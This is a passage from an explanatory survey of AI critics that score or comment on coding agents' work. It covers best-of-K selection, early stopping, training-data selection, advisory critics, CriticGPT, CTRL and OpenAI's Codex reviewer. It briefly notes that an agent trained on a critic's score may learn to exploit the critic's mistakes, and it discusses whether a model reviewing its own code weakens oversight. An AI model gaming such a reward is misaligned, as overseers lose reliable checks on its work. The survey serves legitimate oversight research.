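Their other suggestion, that survival gives credit to particular segments, is more convincing. In the shop, the wrong order and the right order would share one merge label, so it would be hard for a critic to learn much from the pair.

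### What an AUC of 0.69 means for a user

Wang and colleagues also report precision and recall, which are easier to relate to everyday work than an AUC. Of the segments that the best survival critic accepted, 60% survived (precision), and it accepted 87% of the segments that survived (recall). A critic that accepted everything would have a precision of 54%, the share of test segments that count as surviving.

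Suppose the critic judges 100 such segments. Of these, 54 survive and 46 don't:

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Survived (54) | 47 | 7 |
| Did not survive (46) | 31 | 15 |

The critic rejects about a third of the failing segments and 13% of the good ones. About two thirds of its rejections are correct, but the code in 40% of the segments it accepts doesn't survive.

A user with limited time could reasonably start with the segments the critic rejected. Reading those 22 would turn up 15 failing segments, compared with about 10 from reading 22 at random. This makes the critic a modest aid for deciding what to read first, but a user who stopped there would miss the other 31 failures.

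The merge critics are even less useful when they have to give a yes or no. With or without rubrics, they accept at least 99% of the segments that were merged, and their precision of about 0.75 is no better than accepting everything would give. Their scores contain some information about which segments are riskier (AUC 0.64), but nearly all of them fall on the accepting side of the threshold. A stricter threshold would help, but it would also reject more good work.

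In these figures, "failing" means only that some of the agent's code didn't make it into the final change. The user may have found a serious bug or preferred a different layout.

### Copying the annotator

Although o3 already labels the rubrics, a trained critic is still useful, mainly because it can judge new segments faster and at lower cost. In a comparison on ten real segments, o3 took an average of 17 seconds per segment and the trained critic took 1.1. For a program that compares eight attempts one after the other, that means more than two minutes with o3 and about nine seconds with the critic. The o3 labels also don't include a prediction of whether the user will keep the code.

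The trained critic reproduces o3's labels fairly well. Wang and colleagues report a mean AUC of 0.78 over 15 rubrics, all about agent behaviour or infrastructure. The critic is best at recognising an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action (AUC 0.94). Its AUC is 0.81 for insufficient testing, 0.76 for misunderstood intention, and only 0.70 for both scope creep and ignored instructions.

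This order makes sense because a reader can spot a loop from the agent's actions alone but has to compare the work with the request to spot scope creep. The rubrics that matter most for the order list are among the harder ones.

The 0.78 measures the critic's agreement with o3, and Wang and colleagues state that it doesn't measure human-verified correctness. According to o3's labels, agents failed to follow an instruction in 40% of the test segments. That may be accurate, but o3 could also be applying the rubric too broadly, as GPT-5.4 did when it picked out episodes for Tang and colleagues. A critic that reproduced o3's labels perfectly would have an AUC of 1, but it would also reproduce any errors in them.

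Wang and colleagues give the size of this test as 1,547 segments, but their counts and percentages for the individual rubrics imply about 3,550. This discrepancy probably doesn't change the overall result, but it makes it harder to tell how precise the figures are.

### What the released critic predicts before the user replies

OpenHands has released a version of the critic that anyone can download. Its model card lists 26 outputs, one for success and 25 for rubrics. The research paper describes only 24 rubrics, and the card doesn't identify the extra one. The card also lists a maximum input of 256,000 tokens, four times the length used in training. The longer limit makes the critic much less likely to lose the user's request, but the card doesn't show how well it judges sessions longer than those it trained on.

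OpenHands' interface shows the critic's results directly below the agent's final message. According to the user guide *Critic*, the results consist of a success score and, if the user expands them, probabilities for individual issues. These can include "likely user follow-up patterns", so the released critic does try to predict how the user will react.

For the order list, the shop owner might see a low score together with high probabilities of insufficient testing and of a correction. The predicted correction is a useful hint that something is wrong, but only segments with a reply have follow-up labels, so a 40% probability of a correction may mean 40% among users who reply.

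The accuracy of these follow-up predictions is unknown. Wang and colleagues report an AUC for 15 rubrics, but none of these concern the user's reply, even though predictions of that reply are the part of the output closest to standing in for the user. An example in OpenHands' *Critic (Experimental)*, the guide to the command-line version, shows a 76% probability of "Missing Error Handling", which isn't among the 24 published rubrics. The example may be an illustration, or the rubrics may have changed since they were published. Both OpenHands guides warn that the feature is experimental.

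## What can a critic's score be used for?

A critic's score lets a program make decisions about an agent's work before a user reads it. The program can choose among finished attempts, decide whether an attempt is good enough to hand over, or pick examples for training a new agent. A critic that writes advice can also steer an agent while it works. Nearly all the evidence for these uses comes from SWE-bench Verified, where success means passing tests, so there is little direct evidence about users.

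### Choosing the best of several attempts

Coding agents are partly random, and the same agent may solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. Best-of-K selection takes advantage of this:

1. Run the agent K times on the same request, each time in a fresh copy of the project.
2. Have the critic score each finished attempt.
3. Keep the attempt with the highest score and discard the rest.

Suppose the shop's order list should show the newest order first, and three out of eight attempts do this. A random pick is correct 37.5% of the time, and a good critic picks a correct attempt more often. No critic can pick a correct attempt if all eight sort the list the wrong way.

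Wang and colleagues tested how well critics pick a passing attempt, using eight attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Four came from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from one on Claude Opus 4.5. The main results cover only the 148 problems where some attempts passed and others failed. On those, the critic trained on code survival and rubrics picked a passing attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random pick.

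A user would gain less than these 15.9 points, because nobody knows in advance which problems will have mixed results. The published averages imply that all eight attempts passed on about 280 of the other problems and all eight failed on about 72, so the choice of attempt makes no difference there. Over all 500 problems, the gain is about 4.7 points. A separate comparison that appears to cover the whole benchmark shows a similar gain, with 77.8% for the critic and 73.2% for random picks. Perfect selection would reach about 86%, so the critic captures about 38% of the possible improvement. Getting this improvement requires running the agent eight times on each problem.

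Generating four runs for the critic to choose from may be almost as good as generating eight. On the mixed problems, the critic's success rate was 66.7% with two runs, 72.6% with four and 73.8% with eight.

The rubrics seem to matter a lot here. Without them, the survival critic reached only 63.6%, and the merge critic fell from 72.1% to 57.1%. The critic trained only on benchmark attempts and the MSE version of the rubric critic both reached 45.6%, which is 12 points worse than picking at random.

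A critic's AUC doesn't predict very well how useful its score will be. Three of the survival critics had the same AUC of 0.62 on SWE-bench, but their success rates at picking from eight attempts were 73.8%, 63.6% and 45.6%. This is probably because AUC compares attempts at different problems, so a critic can do fairly well just by recognising easy problems. Best-of-K selection only compares attempts at the same problem.

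### Good work or a better agent?

The gain is much smaller when all the attempts come from one agent. The table shows the gain over random selection on problems with mixed results, in percentage points:

| Critic | Sonnet 4.5 only (K=4) | Opus 4.5 only (K=4) | Both (K=8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival with rubrics, BCE-floor | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Survival with rubrics, BCE-round | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
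| Survival with rubrics, MSE | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |
| Survival without rubrics | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Benchmark attempts only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |

The best critic already gained 14.8 points when it chose among four attempts from both agents, so the larger number of attempts doesn't explain the difference.

Part of the gain on mixed attempts plausibly comes from recognising the stronger model's runs. The BCE-round critic was hardly better than chance on either agent's attempts alone but gained 14.2 points when they were mixed. The MSE critic was slightly better than chance on each agent's attempts alone but 12.3 points worse than chance on the mixture, which is hard to explain unless it tends to score the weaker agent's attempts higher.

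Wang and colleagues don't report how often the critic chose each agent or how many problems each agent solved, so this remains an inference. But even a small difference between the agents would matter. If Opus solved 76% of all problems and Sonnet 70%, always choosing an Opus attempt would beat the average by 3 points without judging the quality of any attempt, which is almost two thirds of the 4.7 points.

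Another, more favourable explanation is that two models probably approach a problem more differently than one model does on two runs, so the better attempt may be easier to spot. This could explain the BCE-floor and BCE-round results, but not the MSE critic's.

Wang and colleagues emphasise instead that the critic without rubrics did worse than random on Opus, while critics with rubrics generalised better. The direction of the results mostly supports them. But a user who knows which model is stronger can run that one, and then the best critic adds 3.9 or 2.6 points on the mixed problems. That is about 1 point at most over the whole benchmark, and with so few problems it could easily be chance.

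Selection within one agent can do better than this. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested several critics on agents running on two other models, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen 3.6 27B. With eight attempts at each of all 500 problems, SWE-RM, the critic that answers with a single token, beat random selection by about 3 points for each agent. Yao and colleagues also gave a general model the OpenHands rubrics as a fixed checklist. This did no better than random selection, but the test did not include the trained OpenHands critic.

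### Accepting the first good attempt

Running an agent eight times is expensive, so a program can instead generate attempts one at a time and stop when one is good enough. In Wang and colleagues' version of early stopping, the program accepts the first attempt that scores above 0.5 and makes at most eight attempts. The command-line version of OpenHands offers the same procedure and lets users set the threshold.

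On the 148 mixed problems, using the best critic took 1.35 attempts on average and gained 17.7 points over random selection. Wang and colleagues describe this as an 83% reduction in computation, measured against always running eight attempts. Most users run an agent once, so 1.35 attempts is a 35% increase for them. The average also leaves out the problems that neither agent ever solved, where a good critic would reject all eight attempts.

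The 17.7-point gain is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't give the baseline's success rate, only a gain of 0.0 with 8.0 attempts. If the baseline were the 57.9% of a random pick, early stopping would reach 75.6%. That is more than the same critic achieved when it could compare all eight attempts, even though an average of 1.35 attempts means that early stopping keeps the first attempt at least 65% of the time.

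The results for bad critics make that baseline look even less likely. The critic trained only on benchmark attempts and the MSE critic both pick worse than chance from eight attempts, yet their listed gains from early stopping are 12.9 and 12.8 points. If a critic tends to give its highest scores to failing attempts, accepting the first attempt with a high score shouldn't help by 13 points. Perhaps the real baseline is far below 57.9%, in which case almost any rule would seem to help.

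Comparisons between critics are safer, assuming they share a baseline. The best rubric critic gained 4.8 points more than the benchmark-only critic and needed far fewer attempts (1.35 instead of 5.12). The survival critic without rubrics gained 19.1 points, slightly more than the best rubric critic, and needed 1.76 attempts.

The test on real sessions gives a rough estimate of how much retries would help users. Out of 100 segments, the survival critic would reject 22, of which 7 would have survived. If the agent retried all 22 and the new attempts survived at the average rate of 54%, about 12 would survive instead of 7. The 22 extra runs would therefore raise the total number of surviving segments from 54 to 59. The true gain is probably smaller, since the rejected requests may be harder than average.

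### Stopping a run before it finishes

OpenHands also scores runs that are still in progress. In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith (2026) explain that a low score can stop a run early or make the agent try again, so that a broken attempt never reaches a human reviewer. They don't report how often such a stop is correct, and the early-stopping experiment above can't show this because it scored only finished attempts.

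Yao and colleagues tested an older OpenHands critic, which Wang trained in 2025 to assign a value to every step, by having it score runs after 20, 40, 60 or 80 steps. Choosing runs by these scores worked about as well as choosing at random. It solved 57.8% to 60.4% of problems for the Nemotron agent, compared with 58.6% for random choice, and 63.4% to 64.6% for the Qwen agent, compared with 64.5%. The newer OpenHands critic might do better, but these results are a reason not to assume that a critic of finished work can also judge unfinished work.

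Yao and colleagues' own method, Contextual Early Reward, did much better. It compares several unfinished runs at the same problem. A model writes criteria for that problem and stage, using notes about which evidence was misleading in earlier tasks, and scores every run against the same criteria. The agent continues only with the most promising runs. With a budget of 60 steps, this solved 67.6% of problems for Nemotron and 71.4% for Qwen. The improvement was about half of what perfect selection would bring.

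Early prediction is possible partly because agents tend to stick with their first theory of what caused the bug. Yao and colleagues read through the runs and found that agents often recover from a small mistake, such as opening the wrong file, but rarely abandon a wrong theory of the cause.

The method's token savings vary a lot by model. For Nemotron, it used 9.1 million tokens per problem instead of the 25.2 million needed for eight complete runs. For Qwen, it used 5.0 million instead of 5.1 million. The method also depends on notes from other problems in the same benchmark, where test results were available to check them, and most projects don't have such a collection of notes.

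A critic can intervene at an even finer level by choosing the agent's next action. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes an agent that proposes several actions and a critic that picks one. In the shop, the critic might favour running the tests over adding an export button. Selecting among finished attempts can't guide the agent's next action, because the agent has already taken every step.

### Selecting examples for training

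A critic can also help developers improve the next agent. They use it to score a large collection of past sessions, keep the highest-scoring ones, and train a model to imitate them.

Wang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model that anyone can download. They made three training sets of 3,673 real segments each. One contained the segments with the highest critic scores, one contained segments whose code had survived completely, and one was a random sample. They trained a copy of the model on each set and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

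| Training examples | Problems solved (of 500) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 233 | 46.6% |
| Random segments | 231 | 46.2% |
| Highest critic scores | 239 | 47.8% |
| All code survived | 252 | 50.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that critic scores help identify useful training examples. But the improvement over the base model is only six problems out of 500, or 1.2 points. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so this difference is no real evidence that the critic helped. The 3.8-point gain from surviving code is more promising, though it could also be partly luck.

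If the difference between the last two rows is real, it suggests that an actual verdict is more useful than a predicted one. The difference might also come from the type of work. Every segment with surviving code led to a commit in a merged pull request, while the critic chose from all sessions, including ones where the user may only have wanted an explanation. Even many good explanations may not teach a model much about fixing bugs.

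Developers could also use the score as a reward for training the agent. This is riskier, because the agent may learn to exploit the critic's mistakes.

### Advising the agent as it works

*Steer, Don't Solve* tests a critic that gives advice instead of a score. The critic has only 4 or 8 billion parameters and advises agents that receive no further training. Every 5 or 10 steps, it reads the task, the run so far and its own earlier advice. It checks for 12 types of error, such as repeating a step, misidentifying the problem or continuing after the task is complete, and writes one or two sentences of general guidance. It is instructed not to dictate commands or code. Once the agent has used 100 of its 150 steps, the critic is also reminded to favour submitting the work.

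The smaller version of the critic first learned to imitate Claude Opus 4.6. In a second stage of training, it wrote ten pieces of advice for the same moment in a run. An AI judge picked the best and the worst, and training made the critic more likely to write advice like the best one.

The researchers tested six agents on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the share of problems that each one solved:

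| Agent's model | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Best trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 29.4% |

The gains range from 5.6 to 16.0 points. They are somewhat overstated, because each agent's gain comes from the critic size and interval between advice that worked best on the test problems. But they are too large for this selection to explain them entirely.

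Some of the improvement comes from getting agents to submit a solution at all. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted one in only 36% of its runs without a critic and in 83% with one, and an untrained critic produced about half of the total gain. The results for GPT-OSS-120B are better evidence that training the critic matters. That model already submitted a solution in 95% of runs, and an untrained critic made its results worse, while the trained critic raised its success rate by 14.4 points.

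The case studies include an example of useful advice on a problem in Django, a popular web framework. The agent was using an editing command that inserted another copy of the same method every time it ran. The critic pointed out the repetition and told the agent to rewrite the file in a different way, and the agent then solved the problem. By contrast, the untrained 8B critic complained in 330 of its 354 warnings that the agent hadn't verified its work.

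The critic's advice also helps agents it never trained on. Its training runs came from two agents, and only one of them (Qwen3-Next) is among the six in the table. In a stricter test, a critic trained only on runs by CWM-32B, which isn't in the table, improved the two Qwen agents by 3.6 and 2.6 points. There is less evidence for programming languages other than Python, where each agent gained 2.0 points on a set of 300 problems, or six problems.

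Detailed advice can work much better than general advice when the critic is a strong model. With Claude Opus 4.6 as its critic, Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of problems with general advice and 40.6% with detailed advice. But in 23 of 50 sampled problems with detailed advice, the agent had copied more than 30% of its final code from the critic. When the critic writes that much of the code, it can no longer check the code independently.

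All six agents are weak by current standards, solving at most 22% of the problems on their own. A small critic can evidently help such agents get out of loops and dead ends. It's much less clear that it could help an agent that already solves most of the benchmark, whose remaining mistakes are probably more subtle.

Critics that score finished work can also check it one last time before the agent stops. *Opera* (2026) compares its own critic with two such methods, which it runs whenever the agent tries to finish. If the score is too low, the agent receives an explanation of what is missing and can keep working. For the order list, that would be a good time to mention the missing tests, because the owner hasn't seen the page yet.

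### The standing of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind most of these results, has lost much of its credibility. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and recommended that other developers do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

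One reason is faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test, for instance, requires a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

Faults like this are probably common among the 148 mixed problems, because they make success depend on luck. A critic can't tell from the request which function name the tests expect, so the faulty problems are likely to make a good critic look worse than it is.

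The other reason is contamination, meaning that models saw the problems or their solutions during training. OpenAI found signs of it in every frontier model it tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, one of the two models that produced the attempts for the OpenHands critic. It could recall one fix in detail, including a comment in the code. An agent that remembers a fix may work differently from one that has to find it, and a critic that can tell these runs apart won't necessarily recognise good work on new code.

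Both agents that Wang and colleagues scored also date from late 2025. If newer agents fail on fewer problems, best-of-K selection can improve results less, and the failures these agents still make may be harder to detect.

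## How do critics learn to write review comments?

A critic has to write a comment to tell the shop owner that the list starts with the oldest order. Training a model to write good comments is harder than training it to give good scores, mainly because it's hard to judge which comments are good.

### Why comments are harder to train

Developers can compare a critic's score with one recorded outcome, but no such outcome exists for a comment. A useful comment has to be true and important enough to justify the time it takes to read. "The variable name `o` is very short" is true of the order list but would waste the owner's time. The critic also has to produce the right number of comments, and a good change often needs none.

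The obvious method is to train a model to imitate comments by human reviewers. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026) criticises this approach for treating every human comment as a good example and for assuming that the changed lines contain enough information to write the comment. For example, a reviewer who writes "we don't do it like this here" is using knowledge that isn't in the diff. *Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation* (2025) traces 48% of one automated reviewer's poor comments to missing knowledge about the project, such as its coding standards.

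Lists of known faults are also incomplete. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) used 50 pull requests in which experts had marked 136 issues. Each time people reviewed the pull requests again, they found real issues that the previous pass had missed. At least three AI review tools independently raised each of 41 concerns that weren't on the list. If a critic loses points for every comment outside such a list, it will sometimes lose points for correct comments.

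### Planting bugs on purpose

One way around this is to insert bugs into the code, so that at least one correct comment is known in advance. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) used this method to train CriticGPT, an OpenAI critic from the GPT-4 family. CriticGPT received a question and an answer containing Python code, then quoted parts of the code and commented on them. OpenAI wanted it to help the people who rated ChatGPT's answers for training.

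The training went as follows:

1. A paid contractor edited code by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
3. The contractor compared three critiques by models with their own description of the bug. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it contained nitpicks or made-up problems, and how good it was overall.
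4. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings. It then trained the critic by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward.

In the shop example, a contractor might delete `reverse=True` from a correct version of the orders page and note that the list now starts with the oldest order. A contractor would then rank a critique that mentions the sorting mistake above one that complains about variable names, and another contractor would probably agree.

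Planting bugs seems to help mainly by making contractors agree more often. When they compared critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code with no known bug, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed much more often when they had a planted bug to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that the noisier ratings caused this.

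CriticGPT also used its reward model after training. For each piece of code, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

A higher length modifier favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. OpenAI could therefore choose the balance between precision and recall without retraining the critic.

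### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they sometimes didn't know the library used in the code. McAleese and colleagues don't claim that these contractors were the best reviewers available. On natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and a person had already noticed, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

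CriticGPT also found faults that people had overlooked. OpenAI applied it to ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with its critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

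But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, less often than ChatGPT with a prompt but far more often than the human contractors. In one published example, the task was to open files only from a permitted folder. CriticGPT correctly flagged that a folder with a similar name would get past the check. It also wrongly flagged opening files only for reading as a security risk.

Some contractors wrote critiques with CriticGPT, starting from its comments. They could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. They often kept or deleted comments but added new ones less often. These teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, with fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT alone. But their critiques weren't more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so the people contributed mostly by filtering out bad comments.

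This result is encouraging for oversight, because a person may be able to check a claim about a bug they would never have found. But it depends on whether the person can tell when a comment is false, which can be difficult. Trębacz once needed an hour to discover that a comment was right.

OpenAI also trained models that gave only the probability that somebody had tampered with the code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics that wrote comments still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Critics that write comments can therefore catch bugs that models giving only a score miss, even when the two kinds of model are otherwise similar.

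CriticGPT is now mostly of historical interest. The answers it trained on averaged 300 to 400 tokens, about a hundredth the length of the average OpenHands segment, and the model couldn't look at other files. Planted bugs also differ from natural ones, and before OpenAI added the search procedure, CriticGPT had learned not to mention types of error that contractors rarely planted. On hard competition problems, an early version didn't significantly help contractors tell a working solution from a broken one.

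### Rewarding comments that lead to working code

CriticGPT needed months of human ratings. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic without any. Their method, CTRL, rewards a critique if it helps another model fix the code:

1. A generator writes a solution to a programming problem.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution. It writes an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", without access to any tests.
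3. The generator revises its solution using the critique.
4. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised solution passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

The generator's parameters stay fixed during training, so rewards can rise only if the critic writes more helpful critiques. The critic and the generator both started as the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and the training set contained 18,820 problems, mostly from programming competitions.

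At first, very few critiques lead to a successful revision, so the critic would have little to learn from. Xie and colleagues therefore began with imitation. They gave the model hints from the test results, such as a failing input and the expected output, and had it use them to write critiques. Then they trained the critic to write the same critiques without the hints.

In the second stage, the critic wrote eight critiques of the same solution, and the training compared each reward with the rest of the group:

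advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of the eight revisions pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two successful critiques get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training makes the successful critiques more likely. If all eight revisions pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the critic learns only from solutions where the choice of critique seems to make a difference.

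The table shows the results on CodeContests, a benchmark of difficult competition problems. All figures are percentages of all problems:

| Feedback for the generator | Solved | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic after the first stage | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Fully trained critic | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
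| Fully trained critic, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

Much of the improvement in the second stage came from breaking fewer correct solutions. The generator solved 7.88% of the problems on its first try. About 38% of those correct solutions became wrong after feedback from the first-stage critic, compared with about 11% after feedback from the fully trained critic. Such mistakes do little harm when nearly all solutions are wrong to begin with, but they would be a serious problem for a user whose agent usually gets things right. On MBPP+, a set of easier problems, the generator solved 77.8% by itself, and one round with the trained critic added only one percentage point.

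The critic could also help a stronger model, though not reliably. With GPT-4o as the generator, it raised the share of CodeContests problems solved from 20.6% to 23.0% in one round. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, GPT-4o solved fewer problems with the trained critic (33.4%) than with the untrained one (35.4%).

### Useful to a model, misleading to a person

CTRL's reward depends on what a critique leads to, not on whether it is true. One critique that Xie and colleagues published shows that a critique's accuracy and its results don't always match. The problem was to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The solution counted the substrings that met each condition separately and added the totals, so it double-counted any substring that met both.

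The critique mentioned this overlap, but it also wrongly claimed that the solution failed to consider every stretch, and it recommended going through them one by one. That would give the right answer but be much slower for long strings. Advice like this may help explain why 16.6% of solutions on LiveCodeBench ran out of time with CTRL's critiques, compared with 10.5% without critiques.

A generator can ignore a false claim with little effort, whereas a person may spend an hour on it. The reward also can't measure anything the tests don't cover. If the shop had a test for the order of the list, "Add `reverse=True`" would earn the full reward and "Remove the export button" would earn nothing by itself, although the owner wanted both changes. If no test covered the order, both comments would get the same reward as a useless one.

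Checklists can fill some of these gaps. In *Sphinx*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own version of a merged change, then turned the differences from the merged code into a checklist of points a review should raise. During training, the critic earned a reward for each point it covered, minus a penalty for very long reviews, which can cover more points just by mentioning everything. This method works without tests, but it treats the merged code as the right answer. If the owner had merged code that put the list in the wrong order, a critic trained this way could learn to object to the right order.

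### The Codex reviewer

OpenAI's Codex reviewer works on pull requests in real projects, whereas CriticGPT and CTRL judged short, self-contained programs. Trębacz and her co-authors described the reviewer in December 2025 as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which also write code for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI trained reviewing as a separate task because false alarms are more acceptable from a critic that grades an agent during training than from one whose comments people have to read.

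OpenAI doesn't describe the Codex reviewer's training data or reward in any detail, so we can learn less about training methods from it than from CriticGPT or CTRL. In her talk, Trębacz says the aim is to highlight issues that someone would want fixed. She adds that the training should treat human-written and agent-written code the same way, because otherwise the method would stop working as agents write more code.

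The reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to judge comments on recent commits from popular open-source projects. With only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. According to Trębacz, repository access and the ability to run code helped GPT-5 catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved the results further. The engineers found the comments hard to judge because they hadn't written the code and didn't have to maintain it.

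For the order list, the reviewer could look at the shop's other lists, then create two test orders, load the page and see which one comes first. *SWE-Review* (2026) describes a non-OpenAI model that also explores the repository before it sends the agent structured feedback.

### When a true finding is better withheld

The earlier rule for when a comment is worth posting comes from this formula by Trębacz:

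value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Posting nothing has a value of zero. Suppose the reviewer has three possible comments on the orders page. The numbers are invented, and all costs and values are in minutes of the owner's time:

| Finding | P(correct) | Cost saved | Cost of checking | Cost of a false alarm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
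| The list starts with the oldest order | 0.9 | 60 | 5 | 10 | +48 |
| The export may include another shop's customers | 0.2 | 120 | 30 | 20 | −22 |
| The variable name `o` is too short | 1.0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | −1 |

The first comment is clearly worth posting. The third is certainly true but isn't worth posting. The second concerns the most serious fault, but four times out of five that fault doesn't exist, and the owner would spend half an hour looking for it and lose another 20 minutes to the consequences of the false alarm.

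Running code can make the second finding worth pursuing. Suppose the reviewer logs in as another shop and tries the export. If the fault is real, the reviewer can post the finding with instructions for reproducing it, and the owner needs only 5 minutes to check. The comment is then worth 120 − 5 = 115 minutes. If the fault isn't real, the reviewer posts nothing. With a 20% chance that the fault is real, the investigation is worth 0.2 × 115 = 23 minutes on average, ignoring the cost of computing and assuming the test is always right. Running code can therefore improve both precision and recall, while changing the threshold only trades one for the other.

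Nobody knows these costs exactly, and an overconfident reviewer will still post too many comments. The formula also assumes that withholding a finding does no harm. That may be wrong if teams start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety, which Trębacz warns could happen.

The right threshold also depends on how much harm a missed fault could do. If the shop could lose 10,000 minutes to the export fault instead of 120, the second comment would be worth posting even at a probability of 1%. OpenAI prioritized precision because developers stop using a noisy reviewer, but it lets them change the balance with written instructions. For example, a bank might reasonably accept many more false alarms than someone working on a weekend project.

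### What developers did with the comments

The Codex reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Of those comments, 46% led to code changes, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz also reports that more than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive, and that the reviewer handled over 100,000 external pull requests a day in October 2025. All of these figures come from OpenAI, which makes the reviewer.

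The difference between 46% and 53% has at least two plausible explanations. The reviewer may make more mistakes on code by Codex, perhaps because the same underlying model both wrote the code and is checking it. Or people may care less about fixing code they didn't write. Trębacz concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code and that oversight isn't meaningfully weakened. The figures are consistent with that but don't prove it, because faults the reviewer never mentions don't affect the percentage of comments acted on. She acknowledges that there is no clean way to measure this directly.

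Outside OpenAI, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues compared 15 review tools on public pull requests in March and April 2026, using a language model to match each suggestion with what the developer did next. Codex came fifth in precision, with developers acting on 66.1% of its suggestions on average. It wasn't in the top five for recall, where the fifth-placed tool caught 46.0% of the issues that developers went on to fix. These results fit OpenAI's decision to put precision first.

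The 66.1% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figures, because the benchmark includes only pull requests on which a person did something after the review. This excludes more than half of the reviewed pull requests. Most of the benchmark's authors work for Martian, the company that maintains it, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

Developers may also act on a comment that is wrong. To check this, experts assessed 150 comments from 11 of the tools and judged that 60.7% identified real issues. The tools with more accurate comments in this sample tended to have higher precision on the benchmark (a correlation of 0.69), so developers' actions reflect the quality of comments to some extent.

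### Recall on faults that people already know about

OpenAI also tested how the number of tokens the Codex reviewer can use affects its ability to find faults. The test used faults in OpenAI's own codebase that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. According to Trębacz, the new reviewer found a large share of the serious faults even with a small fraction of the tokens it took to write the code. But its recall was consistently lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people, and fell faster on Codex's code as the token limit was reduced.

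A review budget that saves money and works well for human code may be too small for code written by agents, which is the code that most needs an automated reviewer.

The test set contains only faults that people had already confirmed, so the results are weak evidence of how well the critic finds faults nobody has found. Suppose a project has 100 faults, an earlier reviewer found 50 of them, and the new one finds 45 of those 50. Its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could be as low as 45%, if it finds none of the other 50, or as high as 95%, if it finds them all. The low end is a real possibility because the new reviewer may well miss the same kinds of faults as the earlier one.

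Results on other collections of faults are much lower. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns human reviewers' comments into tests. A coding agent revises each pull request using an AI reviewer's comments, and the tests check whether the revision fixed the problem the human raised. A blog article on the benchmark, *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), reports that revisions based on Codex's comments passed 20.1% of the tests, and that four AI reviewers together reached 41.5%. It also reports that 84% of the AI reviewers' comments were useful, so the tools seem to find different problems from the ones people raise.

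*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) focuses on bugs instead. It contains 584 known defects that a reviewer could in principle detect from the pull request and the repository, and the best systems found only about a third of them.

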